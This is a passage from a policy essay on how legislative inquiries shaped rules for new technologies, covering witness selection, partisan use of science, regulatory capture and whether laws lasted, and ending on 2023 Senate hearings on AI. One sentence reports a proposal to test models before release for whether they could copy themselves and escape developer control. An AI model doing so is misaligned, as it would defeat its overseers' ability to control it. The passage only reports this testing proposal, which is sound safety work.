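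Geddes also found that London supplied 47 per cent of the witnesses from outside government, and that women made up 24.6 per cent of all witnesses. Richard Berry and Sean Kippin had found that women made up 24.7 per cent of the nearly 600 people who gave evidence to Parliament in one month of 2013 (*Parliamentary select committees*). Geddes attributed the pattern partly to short deadlines, which favour people close to Westminster, and to committees' preference for witnesses who perform well. But committees have to call some witnesses, such as the responsible minister, and if most senior people in an industry are men, most of its witnesses probably will be too.

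An open call for written evidence lets in people whom a committee would not invite. Pedersen, Halpin and Rasmussen (2015), in *Who Gives Evidence to Parliamentary Committees?*, compared 6,393 written contributions to Westminster committees with 2,054 oral ones over a year. Individual members of the public sent 18.5 per cent of the written evidence but gave only 2 per cent of the oral evidence. Government bodies supplied 7.1 per cent of the written evidence and 22.8 per cent of the oral, and experts supplied 5 per cent of the written and 8.5 per cent of the oral.

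Among organisations, however, open calls favour those that lobby professionally. Half the written evidence from organisations came from 23 per cent of them, while half the oral evidence came from 27 per cent. In the Netherlands the gap was wider, at 13 and 24 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that inviting witnesses produces fewer but more diverse contributors. That holds for organisations, but their measure of concentration excludes individuals, and committees invite very few of them.

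Written evidence also carries less weight than evidence heard in committee. Several MPs told Geddes that they had no time to read hundreds of submissions, and that staff often read them instead. One said, "you can't rely on evidence which you haven't actually taken as a committee". This helps explain how an inquiry can receive thousands of hostile letters and still reach the opposite conclusion. New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification did so, but it had also heard from the public at its meetings.

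Committees have tried to widen their evidence. *Good Evidence* (Geddes, 2023) drew on interviews with 50 MPs and officials. According to Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, it found a growing emphasis on witnesses' personal experience of a policy, but also that the rising volume of evidence was straining staff. Committees can also use mini-publics, small groups of citizens who study a question and discuss it. *Between diversity, representation and best evidence* (Beswick and Elstub, 2019) drew on more than 60 interviews and found that committees valued mini-publics only in particular circumstances and still preferred the traditional inquiry.

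### Which science each party cites

The third measure is citations, and the best American evidence on it concerns citations of scientific papers. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing records, along with 191,118 documents from think tanks that lean towards one party. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited on average 196 more papers over the next two years.

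The two parties also cited mostly different papers. Only 5 to 6 per cent of the cited papers appeared in documents from both parties. That figure exaggerates the division, because a paper cited only once cannot be cited by both. To correct for this, Furnas and colleagues randomly shuffled the party labels while keeping each paper's citation count the same. By chance, the overlap would have been 12 to 13 per cent, about twice the actual figure. Among papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, the overlap was 31 per cent, against an expected 59 per cent.

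The parties care about different subjects, which could explain some of the gap. The House Energy and Commerce Committee cited more research on guns and e-cigarettes under Democrats, and more on insurance costs and opioids under Republicans. But the gap remained when the researchers paired documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both wrote about the minimum wage. The left-leaning one cited mostly work on who gains from an increase, and the right-leaning one cited mostly work on lost jobs. They had one paper in common among the 62 they cited.

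Trust may also play a part. In a survey of about 3,500 officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and others in politics, 96 per cent of Democrats, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans, at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge.

These figures describe the evidence on a committee's record, not just what its members chose to cite, and they are a weaker guide to what persuaded those members. The hearing records include witnesses' prepared statements, and the researchers assigned each document to the party that controlled the committee. A paper cited by a witness the minority invited therefore counts for the majority.

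A follow-up, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026), put the overlap at 6.7 per cent, against an expected 14.1 per cent. Papers that both sides used were more prominent among scientists and older, which is a problem for inquiries into new technologies, where the research is usually recent. In computer science the overlap was 20 to 25 per cent of what chance would produce, compared with about half in economics.

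Citations can also hide where knowledge came from. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) reports that governments cite think tanks more than any other source for science-based policy information in 13 of 17 policy areas. A report that cites a think tank may rest on a university's experiment, and the think tank chose which experiments to mention.

### Witness counts in the earlier cases

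Few inquiries into the earlier technologies allow a comparison even on the first measure. These five hearings and inquiries do:

| Inquiry | Total | Government and its advisers | Companies and trade associations | Researchers | Non-profit groups | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, scientific advice on GM food, 1999 | 23 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| House, social effects of nanotechnology, 2003 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
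| Senate, automated vehicles, March 2016 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| House, automated vehicles, January 2026 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Senate, automated vehicles, February 2026 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Lords inquiry into nanotechnology in food heard 38 people and the Commons inquiry into "fake news" heard 73, but these totals do not show the balance between groups. The Warnock Committee's files can be used to count written submissions by position, which is a different measure.

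With panels this small, one invitation changes a group's share by 20 or 25 percentage points. The categories also group people who disagreed. English Nature counts as government, but it wanted a moratorium on commercial GM crops while ministers were resisting one. Researchers include both Árpád Pusztai and the scientists who rejected his results. The number of witnesses is also a poor guide to influence. Langdon Winner was one of four witnesses in 2003, and the law included the citizens' panels he proposed.

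A witness count also misses people who never testified. No trial lawyers testified at any of the three vehicle hearings, but their objection to private arbitration helped stop the Senate bill in 2018. The count would miss a company that lobbied in private, so an industry's low share of witnesses does not rule out capture, where rules are bent towards the industry's interest.

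## When industry influence amounts to capture

To find out whether an industry has captured a rule, a researcher has to ask whom the rule serves and who made it do so, not just who testified. Scholars have disagreed about how to do this since 1971, when the economist George Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation".

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

Stigler described regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its ..." (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that a firm can seek four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitutes or help complementary products, and price controls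 that keep prices high. Firms prefer barriers over subsidies because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Industries often get their way because each firm has a lot at stake, while a rule that costs each voter a few pounds a year gives voters little reason to learn about it.

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who benefited from it. In the 1930s, American states set stricter limits on truck weights where railways carried freight over short distances, and he concluded that the limits served railways competing with trucks. But short hauls may also indicate a densely populated state, where heavy trucks endanger more people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Stigler's theory also fits later events poorly. The United States deregulated airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and had by then adopted many environmental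 rules that industry opposed.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show that this has happened, a researcher has to:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that other people could prove wrong.
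2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

An industry's gain does not by itself prove capture, because every regulation benefits somebody. Statements of intent are not enough either. Scholars have often cited an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railways' regulator. Olney expected the regulator to come to share the railways' view and protect them from "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter, not evidence of what the regulator did.

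People disagree most about what the public interest requires. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could infer it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works for an agency that applies a statute, but an inquiry into a new technology usually starts before such a statute exists. A researcher could instead use the purpose the committee wrote into its terms of reference, unless the industry had suggested it.

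Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would have given the public a net benefit of £100 million. If lobbying reduces this to £60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying turns the benefit into a net loss, the capture is strong, and repealing or replacing the whole rule makes sense.

Neither the nanotechnology case nor the automated vehicle case passes all three tests. American vehicle companies pushed openly for wider exemptions and limits on state law, but Congress has not enacted them, so policy did not change. Voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials suited firms that did not want to disclose information, but this does not show that the firms brought the schemes about.

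### Influence that is not capture

Suppose a committee wants delivery drones to stay 50 metres from houses. A drone company that testifies against the distance is only taking part in the inquiry. If its noise measurements show that residents cannot hear the drones at 30 metres, and the committee reduces the distance to 30 metres, the company has persuaded the committee with good evidence, and the residents have lost nothing. It would be capture if the company knew that drones at 30 metres kept people awake and still got the committee to accept that distance.

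The company might also send 4,000 pages of acoustic data a week before the committee's report is due, so that the staff have to rely on the company's own summary. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture", in which participants with enough resources gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of the technical material they submit, even if all of it is true.

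Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribes, threats and promises of a later job as corruption rather than capture. Other scholars count later jobs among the means of capture, because an official may favour a future employer without being promised a job.

### Four arguments that companies bring to inquiries

Companies have used much the same arguments about different technologies. Each one depends on several premises, and a committee can question them separately.

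| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| It is too early to regulate | Nobody knows the technology's effects yet; a rule would rest on guesses; legislators would struggle to correct it; waiting costs little |
| Rivals abroad will win | Somebody will develop the technology anyway; the rule would slow domestic firms but not foreign ones; falling behind would do more harm than the rule prevents |
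| Existing law is enough | The harms are of familiar kinds; general law already forbids them; courts and regulators can enforce it against the new technology |
| Please regulate us | The danger is real; competition stops any one firm from dealing with it alone; a rule for all firms would work; the firms know what it should contain |

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a strong case for waiting to regulate. It draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run a society is scattered among its members, so no central planner can collect it. To regulate automated vehicles well, legislators would need to know how the sensors perform, how people in each town drive and how much risk each person accepts. After a century of interest in the question, scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is harmful. If legislators write a guess about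 a newer technology into law, firms can no longer try the alternatives that might have shown the guess to be wrong.

This is a much stronger argument against detailed design rules than against a duty to report, which legislators can write while knowing very little. Waiting also did little to inform legislators about nanoparticles in food, which hardly anyone was studying, or about Facebook's effects on teenagers, which the company had studied privately.

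*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI companies regularly tell US policymakers that regulation would make the country lose an "arms race" with China. This argument is most convincing when a technology has military uses, because a country that slows down alone may face the same danger from abroad with less ability to respond. But a rule about what firms may sell also binds foreign sellers, so it gives them no advantage in that market. Such a rule could still drive research abroad, which was the British government's reason for refusing a compulsory database of nanomaterials in food research. A committee can ask which firms would move and where.

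This argument can also be used to seek protection from competitors. Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI called the Chinese company DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models. Whatever its security merits, such a ban would be the kind of barrier against competitors that Stigler described.

The case for relying on existing law is strongest when an old harm takes a new form. For example, some websites show countdown timers for sales that never end, or hide a ticked box that starts a subscription. Dickinson argues that no new statute is needed, because the law of fraud covers deception in any medium and consumer protection law does not require proof of intent. Special statutes can also treat similar conduct differently online and offline. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from lawsuits over what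 their users write, but gives offline businesses no such protection.

But a fraud claim helps only people who discover the deception and can prove it. General law works less well when the harm appears years later or the company holds the evidence. It also mostly acts after the harm. No American federal standard covers the software that drives a car, so existing law applies largely through defect investigations and lawsuits after crashes.

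A company that asks for regulation may be sincere. If it pays for safety measures, it can lose customers to competitors that do not, and only a rule for everyone removes that disadvantage. British embryo researchers accepted voluntary licensing in 1985 and then campaigned for a statute that made breaches of the fourteen-day limit a crime. They also wanted to avoid a ban on their research, but the law did restrict them.

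A company that asks for regulation usually proposes the rule as well, which weakens its request. Wei and colleagues report that many firms support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. OpenAI asked Congress for a licensing system in 2023. It also gave European regulators a white paper suggesting a narrow reading of their rules on high-risk AI, according to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023). A committee can test such a request by asking the company to name a rule it would accept that would force it to change what it already does.

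### When a firm gains by asking for rules

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose every AI company must pay £5 million a year for audits. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but 25 per cent for one that earns £20 million. The small company may close, and the large one may gain more by taking over its customers than it spent on audits. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

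There are reasons to doubt that this explains most AI lobbying. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology firms have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that a central AI regulator would also face pressure from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the theory irrelevant to companies that spend billions of dollars training models, because that cost already keeps out most newcomers.

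A firm may also ask for a rule to avoid a stricter one. Olney saw a weak railway regulator as a defence against worse laws, and vehicle companies wanted a federal law that would pre-empt state rules. This motive is easiest to identify when the firm starts asking for a rule only after a tougher proposal appears and stops when that proposal fails.

Companies sometimes support regulation because they need the public's trust. People who cannot check whether a product is safe may avoid every brand after one company's accident, so careful companies have reason to want inspections. They may also support rules that embarrass a competitor, as one interviewee suggested some large companies had done over consumer privacy. In these cases the company and the public can both gain, if the rule is strict enough to justify the trust.

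### Whether haste invites capture

Dickinson argues that legislators who rush to regulate a new technology make capture more likely. They know little about the technology, and the people who know the most about it work for the companies being regulated. Those companies recommend standards close to their own practice, and legislators mistake the recommendations for neutral advice.

The main example is California's privacy law of 2018. A property developer had paid for a ballot initiative that would have let voters decide on privacy rules directly. Legislators rushed through their own law to prevent the vote, relying partly on wording and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson finds that the law was full of vague definitions and exceptions that favoured companies over what voters wanted. When a new agency took over enforcement, large companies commented on its draft rules,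 paid for white papers and hired former officials.

This is good evidence of industry action, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Dickinson says that voters were bypassed but declines to say that their preferences would have made good policy, which leaves no stated public interest to compare the law with. Dickinson also accepts that the law expanded users' rights. It therefore looks like weak capture at most, which is a better reason to amend the law than to wish California had done nothing.

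Haste does not always favour companies. Australia passed its minimum age for social media 11 days after a committee reported without recommending one, and Reddit has challenged the law in court. Slow inquiries can also favour large companies, which can afford to follow them for years when small campaign groups often cannot. Haste is most dangerous when a committee's only source of expertise is the industry, and legislators can fix that by hiring staff or paying independent researchers.

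The essay *reverse regulatory capture* describes how companies can also raise the alarm about capture themselves, in order to stop regulation altogether. Wei and colleagues cite research on how talk of capture helped to justify deregulating Boston's ride-for-hire trade. Dickinson concludes that the only choice is between existing law and whatever Google might want. Companies could use that conclusion in the same way, because it rules out a law that they influence but do not control.

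### The evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. None currently worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees saw a list of ways in which industry can influence policy, and said which mattered most in AI:

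| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, often through funding | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Only one interviewee mentioned companies swamping officials with information. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had emphasised rules that keep competitors out. At the time of the interviews, most did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to national competitiveness, so even this small group would have struggled to agree on a definition of the public interest by which to judge capture.

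The counts reflect what informed interviewees noticed, and Wei and colleagues did not choose them at random. The list may also have prompted some answers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), is more pessimistic and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

In a November 2026 study of public comments on AI, Tran and colleagues looked for information capture, in which businesses overwhelm officials with technical material. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and kept 2,664 after removing short comments and near-copies from mass campaigns. If this were happening, businesses' comments should have contained more technical material than other people's. But businesses cited less than every other type of organisation, and much of what they cited was informal. They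 cited websites about six times as often as research articles, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate.

Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. However, trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, perhaps because companies leave the more demanding work to the associations that represent them. Thirty-eight commenters made 55 per cent of all citations to their own work, and 13 of these commenters were civil society groups, compared with ten businesses.

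Counting citations would miss uncited technical claims, even if there were many of them. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, where bulky material would be, though only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. They could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule, because many of the proposals had not led to one. Even an official reply to a comment is a poor sign of influence. In research they cite on 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

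The study also concerns agencies, not legislatures. American agencies must by law consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, but a congressional committee chooses its witnesses and does not have to respond to the views it receives. A company can influence a committee by suggesting what it should investigate or by meeting its members privately, and neither would appear in a file of public comments.

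## Which rules lasted, and whether the inquiries produced them

A company that bends a rule in its own favour gains little if the next government repeals it, and the public gains little from a good rule that disappears just as quickly. Whether a rule lasts is therefore a separate question from whose interest it serves. A rule is durable if it passes three tests:

1. It binds, meaning that people who break it face a penalty or lose a permission they need.
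2. Its core survives a change of government.
3. Its core survives a change in the technology, even if legislators have to amend the details.

The core of a rule is the part that could not be removed without defeating its purpose. In British embryo law, the core is the ban on working on embryos without a licence or keeping them past a fixed limit. The list of permitted research purposes is a detail.

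Some laws last without ever taking effect. In 2017 the British Parliament passed a law requiring pornography sites to check their users' ages, but ministers never brought the requirement into force and gave up on it in 2019. It stayed in the statute book until the Online Safety Act repealed it.

Other rules are rigid because legislators keep them only for fear of what reopening them would lead to. This was partly true of the EU's 2001 directive on GM organisms. Scientists reported the first plants edited with CRISPR in 2013, but the European Commission did not propose separate rules for them until 2023, after years of governments failing to agree about GM crops of any kind.

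Fear of reopening the subject also gave British embryo law some protection. The 1990 Act set the time limit for most abortions at 24 weeks, so any bill to amend it attracts amendments on abortion. In 2008 MPs rejected several proposals to lower that limit. But Parliament did reopen the rules on research, in 2001 and 2008, and kept the fourteen-day limit both times. That is good evidence that the limit lasted because Parliament supported it, and not just because the law was hard to change.

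### The inquiries and their laws compared

The years in this table run from the inquiry's report, or from the hearing if there was no report, until the law passed. Periods of more than a year are rounded to the nearest year.

| Inquiry | Main recommendation | Law | Years | Later changes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos: Warnock Committee, 1984 | Licensed research up to 14 days | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 | 6 | More purposes in 2001, hybrids in 2008 | In force, with proposals to extend the limit |
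| Nanotechnology: Lords committee, 2010 | Compulsory database of food research | None | – | – | Never adopted |
| GM crops: New Zealand's Royal Commission, 2001 | Proceed with care | 2003 Act on conditional release | 2 | Bill to loosen the rules, 2024 | In force, but no commercial GM crops |
| Gene editing: Commons science committee, 2015 | Regulate a plant's traits | Precision Breeding Act 2023 | 8 | Detailed plant rules, 2025 | In force for plants in England |
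| Social media: Commons culture committee, 2019 | Independent regulator with legal powers | Online Safety Act 2023 | 5 | Ofcom codes | In force |
| Social media: Australian joint committee, 2024 | Duty of care, with no minimum age | Minimum age of 16 | 11 days | Stronger enforcement powers, 2026 | In force, under challenge in court |
| Automated vehicles: Law Commissions, 2022 | New division of responsibility | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | 2 | Regulations still to come | Main system due in 2027 |
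| Automated vehicles: US Senate hearing, 2016 | None, but companies wanted exemptions and a national rule | None | – | – | New bills pending |

Only the British embryo law clearly passes all three tests. The Online Safety Act binds companies and survived the 2024 change from a Conservative to a Labour government. AI chatbots are an early test of whether it can survive a change in technology, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's posts. Labour also kept the Automated Vehicles Act, but its main system is not yet operating. Australia's age limit has not yet faced a change of governing party.

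New Zealand's rule on GM organisms has lasted, but it came from a 1996 Act, not the Royal Commission. The Act bars anyone from releasing a new organism without approval. For crops, the commission contributed a middle course, conditional release, which remains in law, but no company has used it to grow a GM crop commercially.

One of the most durable American rules in these cases, the ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos, went against expert advice. Congress has renewed it every year since 1996, including in 2009, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. The rule also survived the discovery of human embryonic stem cells. In 1999, lawyers for the Department of Health and Human Services concluded that the department could fund work on stem cells if somebody else had paid to extract them from the embryo, and a federal appeals court accepted this interpretation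 in 2011.

### What governments do with recommendations

Benton and Russell's 2011 study of seven Commons committees is the best-known attempt to count how often committees get what they ask for. The committees had made too many recommendations in 13 years to follow them all, so the researchers coded a sample. For each recommendation to central government, they recorded the kind of action it called for, how far it departed from existing policy and how the government replied. They then looked for evidence that the government had done what the committee asked.

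Ministers accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations, and the government later implemented a similar share, at least in part. These were not necessarily the same recommendations, because a minister can accept a proposal and then drop it, or reject it and adopt it years later under another name.

These figures can overstate a committee's influence, because ministers can easily accept recommendations to do what they already planned. They can also understate it, because a count of recommendations misses other kinds of influence. Benton and Russell interviewed people involved in the committees' work and found that committees changed the terms of debates, drew attention to neglected subjects, mediated disputes, supplied evidence that others used, made ministers explain themselves and exposed failures. Officials also avoided decisions that they would have found hard to defend in front of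 a committee. This last effect leaves almost no record, because committees don't make recommendations against decisions that were never taken.

Elston and Zhang's later study followed accepted recommendations for much longer. It covered 524 actions that the government accepted in 2010–12 from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. By November 2020, departments had reported implementing 93.7 per cent of them. Departments accept nearly 90 per cent of this committee's recommendations, more than twice the rate for other committees. The National Audit Office's staff support the committee's work, and the Treasury shares its interest in saving money. A committee that asks ministers to regulate a new industry usually has neither advantage.

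The departments judged their own progress, and Elston and Zhang found signs that some exaggerated it. In 2012, for example, the committee wanted the environment department to publish the information it used to evaluate local plans for managing flood risk. The department promised to complete an evaluation within three years, but it closed the action early without one and pointed to material that was already public. Elston and Zhang also found that departments were slowest to complete actions involving research, analysis and data, and completed the smallest share of them. Committees that study new technologies often ask for these things.

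Committees can also influence bills directly. In *The Role of Select Committees*, a chapter of their 2017 book on how Westminster makes law, Meg Russell and Daniel Gover found extensive committee influence on 12 government bills. Committees helped to set the agenda, informed members, encouraged amendments and sometimes strengthened the government's case. According to an LSE article on the background to the study, John Griffith found in 1974 that many amendments moved by ministers responded to earlier proposals by other members of Parliament, which makes it easy to credit the wrong person for an amendment.

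Russell and Gover studied bills that ministers had already introduced, so their findings show how committees change laws but not how often committees cause them. There is less evidence on draft bills. Caygill's *Building Legislative Capacity* (2024) notes that researchers knew little about the effect of committees' scrutiny of drafts, although it may be one of committees' best chances to influence the government, which dominates the later stages. Parliament has done little to fill such gaps. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny* found that the Commons committee system was not set up to learn from the impact of individual committees.

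### Whether hearings lead to laws in Congress

American researchers have mostly studied what hearings are about and who speaks at them, which is easier to measure than their effect on legislation. In *Congressional dysfunction*, Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2016) classified hearings by the kind of information they focused on and found that members were receiving one-sided information. In a 2021 chapter covering close to 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010, they found that the quality of the information had fallen rapidly in some subjects and much less in others.

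Committees spend markedly less time examining proposed solutions than they did in the 1970s, three researchers wrote in an article quoted in LegBranch's *The Number of Hearings Is Going Down*. As a result, members know less about the bills they vote on and have fewer colleagues who can explain them. A hearing that only describes a problem may make news, but it leaves members without a tested remedy. Roll Call's *Congress waits for a reboot but gets the spinning wheel* (2018) reported that months after the 2018 hearings with the heads of Facebook, Twitter and Google, Congress had not marked up any bill on the issue.

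Lerner (2017), in *Using Ideas As My Maps*, used software to find passages that hearing testimony and bills had in common, first for the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash, and then for four major financial laws. This makes it possible to compare how often bills reuse the language of different speakers. But a match does not show who wrote the passage first, because a witness may repeat wording that staff have already circulated. Comparing the four bills also cannot show whether hearings make a law more likely, because all four became law.

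Broader tests give little support to the idea that outside pressure changes policy. In *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), the sociologist Paul Burstein found that publicly visible advocacy had almost no effect on policy change. He thought information given at hearings was more likely to affect policy, because legislators ask for it themselves. Hearings can also have an effect without a new law, since federal agencies are less likely to repeat an infraction that a committee has raised at a hearing than a similar one that no committee has examined.

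### Early, broad inquiries

The success of the Warnock Committee suggests that an early, broadly based inquiry produces a durable rule. This is true in general only if an early start and a wide range of evidence each make a difference, the content of the law comes from the inquiry, and the rule lasts because of how the inquiry was done.

An early inquiry is neither sufficient nor necessary for a binding rule. Legislators looked at nanotechnology in food when only two products were on the British market, but ministers refused the compulsory database. The Commons culture committee took up Facebook only after it had about two billion users, and a binding law still followed in 2023. Starting early may have helped the Warnock Committee by making its limit easy to accept, since scientists who supported it gave up nothing they could already do. The limit has lasted partly because it restricted them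 little until about 2016, and the proposals to extend it are its first serious test.

Hearing from many people did not guarantee a rule's success either. New Zealand's Royal Commission heard from the widest range of people, but no crop developer has commercially used the compromise it designed. The Warnock Committee also heard a wide range of evidence, but its majority took a position on the embryo's status that only one submission had clearly stated. Its rule gained broad support later, when MPs of all parties could vote as they wished.

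There is stronger evidence that inquiries shaped the content of laws. The term "user-in-charge", for the person in a self-driving car who is not responsible for how it drives, came from the Law Commissions and is now in the Automated Vehicles Act. Such an unusual legal category is unlikely to be a coincidence. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research is weaker evidence, because others had proposed it before the Warnock Committee did.

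Three comparisons help to separate an inquiry's effect from everything else that was happening.

Official advisers in Britain and the United States both accepted embryo research up to fourteen days, so the advice alone cannot explain why only Britain enacted the limit. British ministers put the choice to Parliament in a government bill with time for a vote, whereas the American health department let its advisory board lapse. Germany also appointed a commission in the 1980s, and in 1990 it passed a law that prohibits research on embryos. That law is still in force, which shows that a ban can last as well as a licensing system like Britain's.

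Australia's age limit is a simpler case because it came from party leaders, not the joint committee. But the law followed the inquiry within 11 days, which would look like strong evidence of influence to anyone who knew only the timing.

The British method of inquiry probably explains only part of why Britain passed a law on automated vehicles and Congress did not. A report as thorough as the Law Commissions' might have settled the dispute over injured passengers that held up the American bill, but it would not have secured the bill time on the Senate floor. The comparison suggests that the method of inquiry affects which objections legislators have answered before they vote, but that whether they vote depends largely on the legislature's own rules.

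### Inquiries that follow a decision to legislate

Ministers and committee chairs choose their subjects, and they often choose those on which a law is already likely. Suppose a government faces 100 new technologies and inquiries have no effect whatever. The figures are invented:

| Ministers' plans | Inquiry held? | Technologies | Laws passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to legislate | Yes | 30 | 24 | 80% |
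| Plan to legislate | No | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| No plan | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| No plan | No | 50 | 5 | 10% |

In this example, laws follow 25 of the 40 inquiries (62.5 per cent) but cover only 13 of the 60 technologies that had no inquiry (about 22 per cent). Inquiries appear to make a law nearly three times as likely, although in the example they have no effect.

Several of these inquiries were set up by governments or legislatures that already wanted to act, so the laws that followed might have passed without them. A joint committee on a draft bill is appointed only after ministers have written the bill. The House Science Committee held its 2003 hearing on nanotechnology while it was preparing a bill, and the British government asked the Law Commissions to review vehicle law because it wanted self-driving vehicles on the road. This selection effect explains much less in the Warnock case,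 since ministers had no bill in 1982 and took six years after the report to pass one. Selection can also make inquiries look less effective than they are, when governments appoint them to postpone awkward decisions.

Comparing individual clauses instead of whole laws makes it easier to judge whether an inquiry influenced legislation. Ministers had decided to pass an online safety bill before the joint committee met, but their draft left out fraudulent paid advertisements. They brought these into the bill after the committee asked them to. Because ministers already intended to legislate, this change is better evidence of the committee's influence than the existence of the Act.

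### Party control, regulators and crises

Party control is the strongest alternative explanation for whether a law passes. Lewallen's *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* found that party leaders' greater control over the agenda has changed how committees spend their time and left them less involved in making law. The Kids Online Safety Act, for instance, failed because House leaders never brought it to a vote.

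Party control explains less about how long a law lasts than about whether it passes. A party that can pass a law alone can often repeal its opponents' laws too, so a rule is safer when neither side regards it as the other's. Because Parliament decided on embryo research by a free vote in 1990, Labour did not inherit a Conservative policy when it took office in 1997. American funding restrictions last for a different reason. The ban on funding embryo research is part of a large spending law, so opponents trying to remove it would risk a fight over the department's whole budget.

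A standing regulator can keep a rule working between debates in the legislature. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority could apply the 1990 Act to one project at a time, so Parliament had to intervene only when researchers wanted something the Act did not allow. In 2010 the coalition government planned to abolish the authority and move its work to other bodies, but ministers decided in 2013 to keep it. New Zealand abolished its Bioethics Council in 2009. The council only gave advice, so no clinic or company depended on its permission.

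When a regulator helps a rule last, an inquiry may deserve part of the credit for having created the regulator. The Warnock Committee, for example, recommended the statutory licensing body that may have helped the fourteen-day limit to last. In other cases the regulator came first. The American crash-reporting order for automated vehicles has bound companies since 2021 and survived a change of president, although no hearing produced it.

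Crises mostly affect timing. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, one of three committees the Institute for Government studied in depth, in July 2012, weeks after regulators fined Barclays for manipulating interest rates. In December 2013, it passed a banking law that took up many of the commission's proposals. The Cambridge Analytica scandal made the inquiry into false news similarly urgent.

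Legislatures can pass laws on new technologies without a crisis, as Britain did with both its embryo law and its automated vehicle law. A crisis can also help to stop a law, as Elaine Herzberg's death helped to stop the American automated vehicle bill in 2018.

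## Congress and frontier AI since 2023

By early December 2026 Congress had held hearings on frontier AI for three and a half years without passing a law to regulate the most capable models. In 2023 senators asked what rules AI needed. In 2025 a new majority asked how the United States could stay ahead of China, and by the autumn of 2026 members of both parties were asking who could stop a dangerous model.

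### Altman's licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had missed its chance to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. The senators chose a broad question, and the witnesses testified voluntarily.

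John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness to name specific rules in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, for instance to check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts to audit the results. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

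Critics suspected that a licence would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, a form of regulatory capture. Altman had partly anticipated this by asking senators to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source models.

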